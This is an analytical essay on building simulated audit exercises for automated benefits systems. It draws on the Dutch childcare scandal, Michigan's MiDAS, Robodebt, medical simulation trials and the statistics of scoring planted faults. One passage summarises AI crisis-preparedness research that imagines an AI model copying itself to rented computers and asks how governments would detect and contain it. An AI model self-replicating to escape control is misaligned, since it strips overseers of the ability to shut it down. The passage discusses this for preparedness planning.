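Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that the Dutch tax office used a model to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of inaccuracy. Much of the harm came from the rule that applied once a parent was under suspicion. Between 2004 and 2019, the office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay the full amount, sometimes because of tiny mistakes, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). Social workers removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes.

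The courts should have protected these parents. *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law", 2024), the report of a Dutch House of Representatives inquiry, concludes that administrative judges knew how devastating the policy was and failed to act. Parliament had passed flawed laws and left them unfixed, while MPs and journalists pressed for toughness on fraud. The money the agencies expected to recover also encouraged them to look for fraud even where there was none.

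Some officials knew too. In 2017 the legal adviser Sandra Palmen wrote a memo recommending compensation for one group of parents. An official reconstruction in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's publications portal, suggests that one check delayed another, because her superiors were waiting for the National Ombudsman's investigation and did not take the memo to the head of the tax office.

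### MiDAS in Michigan

MiDAS, Michigan's system for unemployment benefits, made fraud decisions without human involvement from October 2013 to August 2015. *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how. When the system found a discrepancy between an employer's records and a claim, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant did not reply within 10 days online, or 14 days on paper, the system recorded intentional fraud. It did the same for certain multiple-choice answers, even when the claimant denied giving false information on purpose. The form did not mention that not replying would be treated as fraud. One woman who hadn't replied faced a bill for $7,095 in benefits and a penalty of four times that amount.

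No person checked the computer's recommendations, although a consulting firm had advised the agency to have an examiner review them. The firm also suggested that examiners who disagreed with the computer should need a manager's approval, which would have made it easier to agree.

Human review would probably have caught only some of the errors. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers 62,784 fraud findings that the accused had not appealed. The state reversed 85% of the 40,195 that the computer had made alone, and 44% of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the gap may not be entirely due to the investigators. But an auditor who checked only whether a human had taken part would have accepted almost 10,000 findings that the state later reversed.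 Checking the amounts would often have missed the error too, because in most of the reversed cases the claimants had received too much money but had not meant to deceive anyone. The better-known error rate of 93% comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) describes.

Judges who heard appeals noticed the system's errors early. On 29 April 2014 one of them threw out a fraud finding because of "a glitch in the agency's new MiDAS system", after the agency's representative had conceded that there was no fraud. The automatic decisions continued for another 15 months after that ruling. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* quotes it and several similar rulings, which mention lost records and scanned letters that the system could not read.

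In a later opinion in the same case, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan wrote that an agency lawyer's advice against the fraud rules went "unheeded", although it is unclear which director received it. The director who took over in April 2014 testified that she had been unaware of any "issues". She switched off the automatic decisions in August 2015, after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. Meanwhile, a fund that collected the penalties had grown from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, according to the Small Business Association of Michigan. The agency therefore had little financial reason to hurry, though this doesn't prove that money delayed the repair.

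### What an auditor could have found

Many of these causes left plenty of evidence. An auditor needed only the rule and one seasonal worker's payslips to discover what was wrong with averaging. In Michigan, one claimant's record has the word "batch" beside each change of status, meaning the computer made it. The changes came seconds apart, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. The agency's designated witness nevertheless testified that an examiner had made the decision. This case resembles the 14-second review at Eastmere, which suggests that such a fault is neither far-fetched nor too easy.

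Other causes are much harder to capture in a folder of documents. Australia's anti-corruption commission needed 35 days of private hearings with 39 witnesses to work out who had misled whom over Robodebt, even though its investigators could demand documents and summon people to testify.

| Cause | Trace in the files | What an exercise could do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rule | The rule, and cases to try it on | Expose it, if participants work through a case by hand |
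| Missing human review | Decisions made in seconds or at night | Expose it, if participants get the system log |
| Ignored appeals | Rulings that repeatedly name the same defect | Expose it, if appeals fall within the audit |
| Suppressed legal advice | At most a gap, such as a missing attachment | Test whether participants ask for what is missing |
| Political pressure | Perhaps a savings target or a deadline | Imitate it with a role-played superior |
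| Fear of speaking up | Almost none | Imitate it weakly, since participants risk little |

Appeals deserve more space in scenarios than they usually get. Michigan's appeal backlog peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015 (FOX 17, 2016). The state auditor found that judges had upheld fraud in only 8% of appeals (Open Minds, *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud*, 2017). People who appeal are not a random sample, but a figure that low should prompt any auditor to investigate. A trainer could give participants 30 of Eastmere's appeal rulings, with the same defect in 12 of them, and see who asks whether anyone at the agency reads the rulings.

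Legal verdicts are best left out of the answer key because courts may never reach one. Eight years after Michigan turned off the automatic decisions, a federal appeals court granted two supervisors immunity without deciding whether the agency's forms had violated the claimants' right to due process, according to the ruling on FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* page.

In all three countries, though, somebody had already found the problem, so an exercise that ends when the auditor reports the fault stops too early. An exchange in Michigan would make a good inject for the next stage. In September 2015 the US Labor Department warned the agency that a computer may not decide on fraud alone. The director replied that her staff had spent "countless hours" in the manuals and found no such limit. A participant who receives a confident letter like that has to decide whether to drop the finding,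 ask for the manuals or go to someone else.

### Withheld memos and role-played superiors

A scenario can represent suppressed advice as a missing document. Suppose Eastmere's lawyer has advised that suspending payments based on a score is unlawful. The auditor's folder contains the advice and a letter from management saying that the advice concerned an earlier version of the system. It also contains a register listing six attachments, but only five are there. The missing attachment is the lawyer's instructions, which describe the current system. A facilitator playing the records officer hands them over only if a participant asks. The answer key can then distinguish participants who never noticed the missing attachment from those who noticed it but accepted management's letter. The register is essential because without it the exercise would punish participants for failing to guess that a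 document was missing.

A payment can also reveal a gap. The Robodebt inquiry found that the department had paid the consultancy PwC the balance of its fee for a report it never received. An auditor could discover that by matching invoices to deliverables, but the reason is harder to find. When the anti-corruption commission asked PwC for any record of an instruction or decision not to finish the report, it received eight documents, and none contained one.

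To simulate political pressure, a facilitator can play the auditor's director, who phones halfway through to say that the minister will announce the savings tomorrow and the legal question is settled. The designers decide beforehand what a good response would be, such as recording the concern and sending it to someone outside the director's chain of command. A participant who gives in to a pretend director would probably give in to a real one, but standing firm is much weaker evidence of how someone would act under real pressure, because nobody's promotion is at stake in the exercise.

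It is easier to test whether a channel exists for a warning than whether a person is brave enough to use it. An organization can use an invented memo to test whether Eastmere's lawyer could send the advice to an ombudsman without a manager's permission. It can use an invented ruling to test whether a decision against the agency reaches the person who can change the rule. The results of these tests don't depend on anyone feeling afraid.

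### Approvals with little behind them

Most sets of scenarios should probably include an AI system that was approved without substantive safeguards. In *Governance Readiness Gaps in Organizational AI Deployment*, dos Santos and Mosconi (2026) studied 1,757 AI deployments in the US government's public inventory and found that a majority reported approval by an internal review, but only a small fraction reported substantive safeguards. Sorting systems by risk did not solve this problem. Approvals were associated with more deployment and safeguards with less, so an agency in a hurry may be tempted to get approval without adding safeguards.

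Agencies chose what to report in the inventory, and some may have left out safeguards they have. The inventory is therefore weak evidence of how often safeguards are missing. But it is good evidence that an auditor will often find an approval with no account of what the reviewers checked. Dos Santos and Mosconi also identify limited access to vendors' systems as a source of governance failure. At Eastmere, a trainer could add a signed approval form whose only supporting document is the vendor's brochure.

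### Choosing a set of scenarios

A designer who has just read about Robodebt will tend to write scenarios about harsh agencies that wrongly demand money. According to a newspaper's sources cited by NL Times (2026), at least 20,000 of the 44,000 people the Dutch government compensated for the childcare scandal were not victims, and senior officials and politicians repeatedly ignored internal warnings. If the sources are right, the state again ignored warnings, but this time it wrongly paid people instead of wrongly demanding money. Auditors who had trained only on wrongful accusations might not have looked for wrongful payments.

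*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) offers a more systematic way to choose scenarios. The paper is about how governments would respond to catastrophes, which is far from auditing a benefits agency, but the method applies to both. The paper warns that 12 of the 15 scenarios the US government once used for national emergency planning involved terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities officials thought they needed.

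To avoid this, they take four classes of threat: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, and the use of AI in biological and in cyber attacks. For each class they choose three questions with two possible answers. For cyber attacks, the questions are whether somebody intends the harm, whether a few actors or many have the capability, and whether the AI acts by itself or a human approves its actions. Three such questions have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, and the designers look for a scenario to fit each one, however unlikely it seems. When several fit, they choose the more severe. (How severe a test should be is a problem that bank supervisors know well.)

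For a benefits agency, the questions could be whether the fault lies in the rule or in how staff apply it, whether claimants or taxpayers lose, and whether the evidence is in the files or someone is withholding it.

| Fault in | Who loses | Evidence | Possible scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Claimants | In the files | Silence counts as fraud, as in Michigan |
| Rule | Claimants | Held back | Officials conceal the instructions behind legal advice, as in Robodebt |
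| Rule | Taxpayers | In the files | The system pays every claim below a score that nobody has validated |
| Rule | Taxpayers | Held back | Managers suppress a warning that a compensation scheme has no proper eligibility test |
| Practice | Claimants | In the files | Officers suspend payments after 14 seconds, as at Eastmere |
| Practice | Claimants | Held back | A manager tells officers in person to suspend first and read later |
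| Practice | Taxpayers | In the files | Officers release every flagged claim on Fridays to clear the queue |
| Practice | Taxpayers | Held back | Staff know that a colleague approves friends' claims but are afraid to report it |

Robodebt and MiDAS occupy only the first two rows. The table doesn't show how common each failure is, so a trainer with time for three scenarios still has to choose among them. I also had to choose the table's questions. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that another team would pick different ones, and claim only that their method makes the bias visible. My three questions leave out the vendor, so none of them would prompt a designer to write about a software update that changes every score overnight.

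### Faults that nobody imagined

That blind spot illustrates the general objection that designers can plant only the problems they can imagine. A team could pass all eight exercises and still fail at a ninth problem that nobody had thought of. Britain prepared for a pandemic for years with influenza at the top of its risk register, but its plans did not account for people without symptoms spreading COVID-19.

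Mengesha and colleagues reply that a government can work out what it must be able to do without predicting the cause. Imagine that an AI model copies itself to rented computers. Officials can ask who would detect it, which agency would be in charge and what legal powers they would need to shut it down, and several of the answers would matter in quite different crises. The researchers list 65 capabilities, each an action on a target, such as containing a deployed system. For each scenario, raters judge whether a capability is applicable (A), and score its effectiveness (E) and its harmful side effects (X) from 1 to 3. A "no-regret" capability is one that does well on this count across many scenarios:

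number of scenarios in which A holds, E ≥ 2 and X ≤ 2

Raters also judge whether a government could use the capability without preparation and whether anything could replace it. In the pilot, mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under nearly every decision rule. But when only decisive capabilities (E = 3) counted, mobilizing institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while the share for containing deployed systems rose to 32%.

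These rankings are illustrations at best. The team did the rating itself and covered 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. The full matrix would pair all 65 with 28 scenarios, giving each rater 1,820 combinations to judge. The method also assumes a generally competent government, so it identifies what a state would need but not whether any particular state has it.

The reply is more convincing about how an organization responds to a problem than about whether it can notice one. Eastmere can test whether it can stop all suspensions within a day, find everyone affected and pay them back, and the result would be useful whether the cause was a bad rule, a lazy officer or a faulty update. Real agencies do fail at this. Michigan mailed one claimant a new decision on her case in October 2016, and the letter came back as undeliverable.

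But nobody stops a system until someone has recognized that it is doing harm, and whether anyone recognizes it depends much more on the kind of fault. Designers can at least ask claimants, front-line staff and appeal judges to think up and write some of the faults. These people tend to encounter the failures first, and in Michigan the judges had been describing them for more than a year.

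## Do people trained on invented cases do better on real ones?

Medical researchers have tested training on invented cases far more thoroughly than auditing researchers have. People who train on simulated patients do better in tests straight afterwards, often by a wide margin, but the evidence that real patients benefit is patchy. It is still unclear whether such training helps auditors with real cases, because the best-known experiments tested them on other invented ones.

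### Large gains on the day

Mitchell and Ivimey-Cook (2023), in *Technology-enhanced simulation for healthcare professionals*, pooled 59 randomized trials that compared digital simulation with ordinary teaching on the same topic. The doctors, nurses and students in these trials practised on computerized mannequins, in virtual reality or on virtual patients. To combine exam marks with ratings of surgical technique, the researchers expressed each result as a standardized difference:

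effect size = (mean after simulation − mean after ordinary teaching) ÷ standard deviation

The average effect was 0.80 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.60 to 1.00. If an exam has a standard deviation of 10 points and the conventionally taught group averages 60, an effect of this size puts the simulation group's average at 68, higher than 79% of the other group's scores. The groups still overlap a good deal. A randomly chosen person from the simulation group would outscore a randomly chosen person from the other group about 71% of the time.

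The effect of any particular course could differ considerably from 0.80, because the results varied widely. Chance explained only about 15% of the variation, and the rest reflected real differences between the trials and between the outcomes they measured. Courses longer than a day averaged 0.94 and single-day courses 0.58, although the intervals overlap. For practising doctors, who are probably the closest match to working auditors, the estimate was 0.64, with an interval from −0.16 to 1.44, which is compatible with a very large benefit or with none.

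An earlier review by Cook and colleagues (2011) had found larger effects on some measures:

| What the trials measured | Cook and colleagues | Mitchell and Ivimey-Cook |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, in written exams | 1.20 | 0.55 |
| Time taken | 1.14 | 0.57 |
| How people carried out a procedure | 1.09 | 0.92 |
| Results of the procedure, rated by experts | 1.18 | 1.16 |

Most of the studies in the earlier review compared simulation with no training, so its figure of 1.20 for knowledge includes what an ordinary lesson would have taught. In the newer trials, the other group had a lesson, and simulation's advantage in knowledge is less than half as large, while its advantage in results is almost the same. The two reviews used different methods, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a lecture is a reasonable way to teach auditors what a regulation requires, and that invented files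 are more useful for practising the search for a breach.

All 59 trials tested people outside the simulator, some on real patients and others on cadavers or pigs, so the gains do carry over to a new setting. But the tests came immediately after the training, and a nurse may not need the skill for another eight months. *Progress in educational theory and translational implementation of simulation-based education* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 sources and found little consistent evidence about retention beyond five months. Studies of whether nurses used their new skills at work usually covered a short period or relied on the nurses' own reports. Evidence on deaths and serious complications "remains methodologically limited", with small samples, single hospitals and short follow-up.

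In surgery, there is stronger evidence that simulator training improves trainees' performance than that it improves patients' outcomes. In *The impact of surgical simulation on patient outcomes*, Meling and Meling (2020) found 19 randomized trials that tested simulator-trained groups on real patients. In 13 of them, the trained group did significantly better on at least one measure, such as an expert's rating or the length of the operation. Four trials recorded what happened to patients afterwards, and only one of those found a benefit. In that trial, surgical trainees practised hernia repair until they could complete a set task in under two minutes twice in a row. Their patients had fewer complications and overnight stays, but the same rates of recurrence and groin pain after three months.

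The trials had a median of only 22 operators, so the other three could easily have missed a real benefit. Still, better ratings of auditors don't guarantee better audits, so a programme would need to measure the audits before claiming to improve them.

### One skill followed into the delivery room

The most informative case is shoulder dystocia, an emergency in which a baby's head is born but a shoulder gets stuck behind the mother's pubic bone. Staff have a few minutes to free it with a known series of manoeuvres. Pulling too hard can damage the brachial plexus, the nerves that run from the neck to the arm.

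Southmead Hospital in Bristol began training all its maternity staff in 2000, with a one-day course on emergencies that included half an hour of practice on shoulder dystocia. The course became a package called PROMPT, which other hospitals now use. In the first evaluation, by Draycott and colleagues in 2008, injuries fell from 9.3% of shoulder dystocia cases to 2.3%, according to *Practical obstetric multi-professional training (PROMPT)* (Papageorgiou, Brodowski and colleagues, 2025). *Prevention of brachial plexus injury* (Crofts, Lenguerrand and colleagues, 2016) covers the 12 years after training began at the hospital and reports that the rate of nerve injury fell from 7.4% before training to 2.3%, and later to 1.3%. Among the last 562 cases, no baby had an injury that lasted more than a year.

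Staff behaviour changed as intended. The notes recorded a recognized manoeuvre in 46.3% of cases before the course, 92% in the early years after it and 99.8% in the later ones. Better note-taking may explain some of that increase, but the increase still makes the training a more plausible cause of the drop in injuries than the injury figures alone would.

Other hospitals have reported similar results. *Effects of shoulder dystocia training on the incidence of brachial plexus injury* reports that the injury rate at one hospital fell from 30% of cases to just under 11%. But these are before-and-after comparisons at single hospitals, where other things were changing too. Hospitals are also more likely to start a training programme after a period with many injuries, and to publish the results if they are good.

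Injuries per case can also fall because staff diagnose more mild cases, even if no baby is better off. Wagner, Bell and colleagues (2021), in *Interventions to decrease complications after shoulder dystocia*, combined 16 studies and found that after training, injuries fell from 12.1% to 5.7% of shoulder dystocia cases, while diagnoses rose from 1.2% to 1.7% of vaginal births. Trained staff probably recognize more of the mild cases, which rarely lead to injury. Across all births, they estimated that the risk of injury roughly halved, but the uncertainty interval ran from a 79% reduction to a 26% increase.

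Southmead's figures can be checked for this problem by using the numbers of vaginal births that Papageorgiou and colleagues give:

| Period | Vaginal births | Shoulder dystocia cases | Nerve injuries | Injuries per 10,000 births |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–99, before training | 15,908 | 324 | 24 | 15.1 |
| 2001–04, early training | 13,117 | 262 | 6 | 4.6 |
| 2009–12, late training | 17,073 | 562 | 7 | 4.1 |

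The early improvement remains when measured per birth, because staff diagnosed shoulder dystocia in about 2% of births both before and just after training began. The later improvement mostly disappears. By 2009–12 the hospital was recording the condition in 3.3% of births, so the rate per case nearly halved while the rate per birth barely changed. A study of almost 114,000 deliveries in Helsinki, summarized by MDedge (2022), shows both a real improvement and the exaggeration that comes from recording more cases. The share of shoulder dystocia cases that led to permanent injury fell from 43.5% to 6.0%, but recorded cases had tripled. Permanent injuries fell from 0.05% to 0.02% of all births, which is still a large improvement.

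An organization that trains its AI auditors could make the same mistake. If the auditors start reporting trivial departures from procedure, the share of reported faults that harm anyone will fall, and a manager could take this as evidence that the organization has become safer.

### What happened in randomized trials

Two large trials gave less encouraging results. *Effect of hands-on interprofessional simulation training for local emergencies in Scotland*, by Lenguerrand, Winter and colleagues, reports a trial that introduced PROMPT in 12 maternity units in random order, so that later starters could serve as a comparison for earlier ones. The trial measured the proportion of babies whose Apgar score, which rates a newborn's condition out of 10, was below 7 five minutes after birth. Among 87,204 births, the proportion was 1.32% before training and 1.59% afterwards.

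After adjustment for the trend over time, the planned analysis suggested that the training reduced the odds of a low Apgar score by about a fifth, though the confidence interval just included no effect. But several units had started earlier or later than planned, and two never started. When the researchers used the actual starting dates, the odds ratio was 1.01, meaning no difference. The second analysis better reflects when units began training, but those times were no longer random, so neither result is quite satisfactory. Lenguerrand and colleagues concluded that the training, as implemented, had no effect on low Apgar scores. Papageorgiou and colleagues, who run PROMPT at a hospital in Hannover, list the trial under "worsened outcomes", which the adjusted figures don't support.

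Fransen, van de Ven and colleagues randomly assigned 24 Dutch maternity units to a one-day teamwork course at a simulation centre or to no course (*Simulation-based team training for multi-professional obstetric care teams to improve patient outcome*, 2017). Over the next year, a combined measure of complications was the same in both groups. Injuries from shoulder dystocia were about half as common in the trained group, but this might be chance, because the confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.25 to 0.99 and this was one of several outcomes.

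Van de Ven, Fransen and colleagues (2017), in *Does the effect of one-day simulation team training in obstetric emergencies decline*, compared the units quarter by quarter. In the first three months, 0.06% of births in trained units led to such an injury, against 0.26% in untrained units. They found no significant difference after that and suggested repeating the course every three months. If births were spread evenly, though, the first-quarter rates amount to roughly 2 babies against 9, which is too few to show when skills fade.

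Cochrane's *Simulation-based obstetric team training to improve the overall outcome*, a review of eight randomized trials, concludes that the training may make little or no difference to combined measures of harm but probably improves how teams perform at work. It also concludes that the training probably reduces injuries from shoulder dystocia, but this rests on one trial with the same figures as the Dutch trial, so it doesn't independently confirm the Dutch result.

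Several things could explain why Southmead did so much better. It trained its own staff together, on site and year after year, while the Dutch units sent people away for a day. In Scotland, according to Papageorgiou and colleagues, several units left out the shoulder dystocia session, and the units probably did not reach the 90–95% of staff trained in more successful programmes. The Scottish trial therefore provides little evidence about whether practising the manoeuvres prevents nerve injuries, and much more about what happens when a health service hands out a training package and leaves each unit to run it.

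A study also needs to measure an outcome that the training could change. Most babies with low Apgar scores have not had shoulder dystocia, so even perfect training in the manoeuvres would barely change the average. Southmead measured the injury that the training was meant to prevent. An equivalent study of auditors would teach them a particular check, such as comparing signed declarations with the system log, then record how often they make that check in real audits and what they find. An organization's total number of complaints would be a poor measure, because hardly any complaints depend on whether an auditor opened the log.

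This evidence suggests that frequent practice of a well-defined task, by nearly everyone who has to do it, can prevent real harm, and that a general course on handling emergencies often won't. It doesn't prove that Southmead's training caused the whole improvement.

### How real does it have to look?

In medical training, expensive, realistic simulators seem to add little over simpler ones. In *The Minimal Relationship Between Simulation Fidelity and Transfer of Learning* (2012), Norman, Dore and Grierson compared high- and low-fidelity simulation across studies of listening to hearts, surgical techniques and managing emergencies such as cardiac arrest. Both kinds were better than no training, but the realistic kind rarely had a significant advantage, and the average difference was only 1% or 2%. Many of the studies were small, so the lack of significant differences is weak evidence on its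 own, and the small average difference is more persuasive.

Hamstra and colleagues replied in 2014 that "fidelity" mixes up *physical resemblance*, or how far the simulator looks and feels like the real thing, with *functional task alignment*, or how far it makes the same demands on the learner. They proposed dropping the word altogether. A rubber tube can be a good model of a blood vessel for someone learning to stitch, while a lifelike mannequin is useless for that purpose if its skin is too stiff to stitch. Xu and colleagues also favour matching the task over visual realism, citing a 2025 randomized trial in which people learning to insert a central venous catheter performed better on models that matched the task more closely.

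This distinction helps explain an apparent exception. In a trial described by Papageorgiou and colleagues, 94% of staff who had trained on a high-fidelity birthing mannequin later managed a simulated delivery, compared with 72% of those who had used a simpler one. They also pulled less hard. This is a substantial advantage, though the review calls it minor. Staff managing shoulder dystocia have to judge how hard to pull, so a mannequin that gives a realistic sense of force resembles the task as well as the body. However, only 22% of the high-fidelity group called for a paediatrician, compared with 47% of the others.

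Realism can even do some harm early on. Mitchell and Ivimey-Cook cite evidence that beginners who start with high-fidelity simulation may become overconfident.

For Eastmere, the fictional benefits agency, letterheads and upside-down scans provide physical resemblance. Task alignment depends on whether participants have to decide, as an auditor would, which records to request, which two documents to compare, and when to stop looking. If a trainer stapled the system log to each case file so that nobody overlooked it, the files could look perfect, but participants would no longer practise the most important step, which is realizing that a log exists and asking for it. A plain spreadsheet that they had to request would be better training.

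But a covert test, unlike a lesson, needs convincing letterheads even when they don't help anyone learn, because a reviewer who notices that a file looks fake will stop treating it as real.

### What feedback and debriefing add

After a simulation, a facilitator normally leads a *debriefing*, a structured discussion of what people did and why. In one widely used format, participants describe what happened, analyse it, and then discuss how to apply the lessons at work.

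Tannenbaum and Cerasoli pooled 46 samples with 2,136 participants in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (2013). The average effect was 0.67 standard deviations, so the typical person or team that had a debriefing did better than about three quarters of those that hadn't. A later analysis by Keiser and Arthur (2021) found an effect of 0.79. These effects are large for a method that needs only a room and a competent facilitator. However, much of the evidence comes from simulated tasks, so it is stronger for improvement in the next exercise than for better work a year later.

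Feedback may also make skills last longer. Xu and colleagues mention a 2025 review of resuscitation training for healthcare staff, which found that staff stayed competent for up to 12 months when they trained with feedback from a mannequin, video or simulation. After traditional instructor-led training, their performance declined significantly after six months.

Auditors especially need feedback because their ordinary work gives them so little of it. A midwife knows within minutes whether a manoeuvre has freed the baby. An auditor who misses a fault writes a clean report, and if the fault ever comes to light, it may be years later, after the auditor has left the firm. An invented case with an answer key can provide feedback the same afternoon, which may be its greatest advantage over experience.

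### Experiments with auditors

In *The Effects of Instruction and Experience on the Acquisition of Auditing Knowledge* (1994), Bonner and Walker taught people to use a company's financial ratios to work out which error might have caused unusual figures. They varied the instruction and the feedback on practice cases. Practice without feedback taught people little. Feedback that gave only the correct answer helped people who had been taught the reasons behind the rules, but not those who had been taught only the steps. Feedback that explained why an answer was correct helped both groups.

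Earley (2001) trained novice auditors to assess property valuations, in which the rent, the vacancy rate and the expected return have to make sense together. She studied two aids to learning that are easy to add to an exercise: having trainees explain the reasoning behind a valuation to themselves, and giving them feedback that explained that reasoning.

At Eastmere, "You missed claim 0413" would be outcome feedback, which could teach a trainee only that claim 0413 was faulty. Explanatory feedback would show how the 14-second review, the overlooked letter and the staffing plan were connected, and the trainee could use that reasoning at another agency. A trainer could also ask participants to explain a properly reviewed file before showing them the answer key, since they need to learn why a file is sound as well as why one is faulty.

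Both experiments tested participants on more invented cases, and neither followed them into real audits. There also appears to be no published trial that gave trainee AI auditors invented files to work through and then checked the quality of their real audits. The case for such training therefore rests on evidence from medicine and related accounting tasks, and on general findings about feedback. This evidence is a decent reason to try the training, but it doesn't support a training provider's promise of better audits.

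A proper trial would be difficult because nobody has a complete list of a real organization's faults. If an auditor reports none, either there were none or the auditor missed them. Researchers could randomly assign trainees to invented files or ordinary classes, then have experienced auditors repeat a sample of each trainee's real audits without knowing which training the trainee had received. This would be expensive, and the experienced auditors would also miss some faults. A cheaper study could count how often each group asked for system logs or appeal rulings in real audits, which would at least show whether the training had changed what they did.

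### When training teaches the wrong thing

Practice can also make people worse at a real task if the simulation responds wrongly to what they do. On 12 November 2001, American Airlines Flight 587 hit turbulence from the wake of a Boeing 747 shortly after leaving New York's Kennedy airport. The first officer pushed the left and right rudder pedals hard in turn. Within seconds, aerodynamic forces tore off the tail fin, and the crash killed all 260 people on board and five on the ground.

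The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, concluded in 2004 that the first officer's rudder movements were unnecessary and excessive. It listed the design of the Airbus A300-600's rudder system and parts of the airline's training as contributing factors. One simulator exercise in that training began with an encounter with a large aircraft's wake. The simulator then rolled the plane steeply and, for a time, suppressed the effect of the pilot's controls so that the roll could develop. This gave pilots the intended practice in recovering from an extreme angle.

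The exercise also gave pilots a false picture of wake turbulence. In the simulator, an encounter caused a violent roll that normal control movements couldn't stop. In a real airliner, wake turbulence seldom causes anything so extreme, and the controls work throughout. The investigators thought the exercise could have led the first officer to believe wake turbulence required aggressive action. A captain who had flown with him years earlier recalled him using the rudder forcefully in a wake encounter and saying that the airline's course had taught him to. Many other pilots took the same course without crashing, so it can't be the only cause, but the investigators convincingly explain how a useful exercise could leave behind a dangerous habit.

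Invented audits can give similarly misleading responses. If every short review in the exercise is a bad one, trainees will learn to treat speed as proof of a bad review, and if they find a fault in every fifth file, they may come to expect faults that often at work. At Eastmere, the records officer hands over the missing attachment as soon as a participant asks, so that the exercise can continue. After a few scenarios like this, a trainee could conclude that agencies produce whatever an auditor requests, though the officials behind Robodebt did not. A trainer could fix this by having the records officer sometimes send the wrong document with a polite note, and seeing whether anyone reads the document closely enough to ask again.

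## What does a score on planted faults show?

Suppose an auditor works through Eastmere's 200 case files and reports 34 of them as faulty. According to the answer key, 16 of the 34 are among the 20 that the trainer planted, and the other 18 are sound. "Found 16 out of 20" is a respectable result, but it leaves out the 18 wrong accusations. Three measures cover both:

| Measure | Meaning | This auditor |
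|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | Share of the faulty files that the auditor flags | 16 of 20 = 80% |
| False-alarm rate | Share of the sound files that the auditor flags | 18 of 180 = 10% |
| Precision | Share of the flagged files that are faulty | 16 of 34 = 47% |

The hit rate and the false-alarm rate only make sense together, since an auditor who flags every file has a hit rate of 100%, and one who flags none has a false-alarm rate of zero. Accuracy, the share of all files judged correctly, is misleading. This auditor judged 178 of the 200 files correctly, or 89%, but declaring all 200 sound without opening them would have scored 90%.

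### The same auditor at a real agency

Precision depends on how common the faults are, so it doesn't carry over from an exercise to real work. Imagine that the auditor moves to an agency where 1% of files contain this kind of fault, and performs exactly as well as before. Out of 10,000 files, 100 are faulty and 9,900 are sound. The auditor flags 80% of the faulty ones, which is 80 files, and 10% of the sound ones, which is 990. Precision is therefore 80 ÷ 1,070, or about 7.5%. In general, with hit rate h, false-alarm rate f and base rate b,

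precision = h × b ÷ (h × b + f × (1 − b))

Anyone following up these reports would have to check about 13 files for each real fault, which takes almost six hours at Eastmere's 26 minutes a file. The checking could still be worthwhile if each fault means a family without money, because the auditor has narrowed 10,000 files to 1,070 that contain most of the faults. But a manager who had seen the exercise and expected 47% would think the auditor had become much worse.

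For half of the flags to be right at a 1% base rate, the auditor would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.8%. Eastmere has too few sound files to show that an auditor's rate is that low. An auditor who wrongly flags none of the 180 could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 1.7%, at which two flags in three would be wrong. To support the claim, the auditor would have to review around 370 sound files without a false alarm, which most participants would find very tedious. Trainers usually don't know the real base rate, but they can report the hit and false-alarm rates and calculate precision for several plausible base rates.

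### Twenty faults are a small sample

Luck affects the hit rate too. If an auditor finds 16 of 20 planted faults, the 95% confidence interval for the true hit rate runs from about 58% to 92%. With 160 of 200, it would shrink to between 74% and 85%. An auditor who misses 14% of faults in the long run would still find all 20 about one time in twenty, since 0.86 to the power of 20 is roughly 0.05.

These calculations treat every faulty file as a separate test, like tosses of a coin. At Eastmere the 20 faults have the same cause and leave the same trace. An auditor who asks for the system log and compares reading times with page counts will probably find nearly all of them, while one who never thinks of the log may find hardly any. Most of the score therefore depends on a single decision. A common correction for this kind of overlap is

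effective number of tests = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of faults and ρ is the correlation between an auditor's results on any two of them. If ρ were 0.5, Eastmere's 20 faults would be worth about two independent tests. If it were 1, they would be worth one.

Adding more hasty reviews to Eastmere would barely improve the estimate of an auditor's general ability. Using five small organizations with four different faults each would improve it much more, and would also show whether someone who does well at a benefits agency struggles at a hospital. However, writing five sets of procedures and staffing plans takes more work than writing one.

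### Rare faults are easier to miss

The calculation for the real agency assumed that the auditor would still catch 80% of the faults when they became rare. Research on visual search suggests that this is optimistic. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a 2005 study in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for targets in artificial baggage scans. When the share of scans with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose fourfold. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites a later study by Wolfe's group that found the effect in newly trained airport screeners as well.

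The best evidence from real work comes from Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 normal ones into the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists at a US hospital. This raised the share of cancers in the queue only from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing an inserted case. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

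The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the number of cancers, and people who know they are being tested may behave differently. But Evans and colleagues point out that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. The result is awkward for anyone scoring planted faults, because the same people, reading the same cases, had a hit rate of 88% in the exercise and 70% at work.

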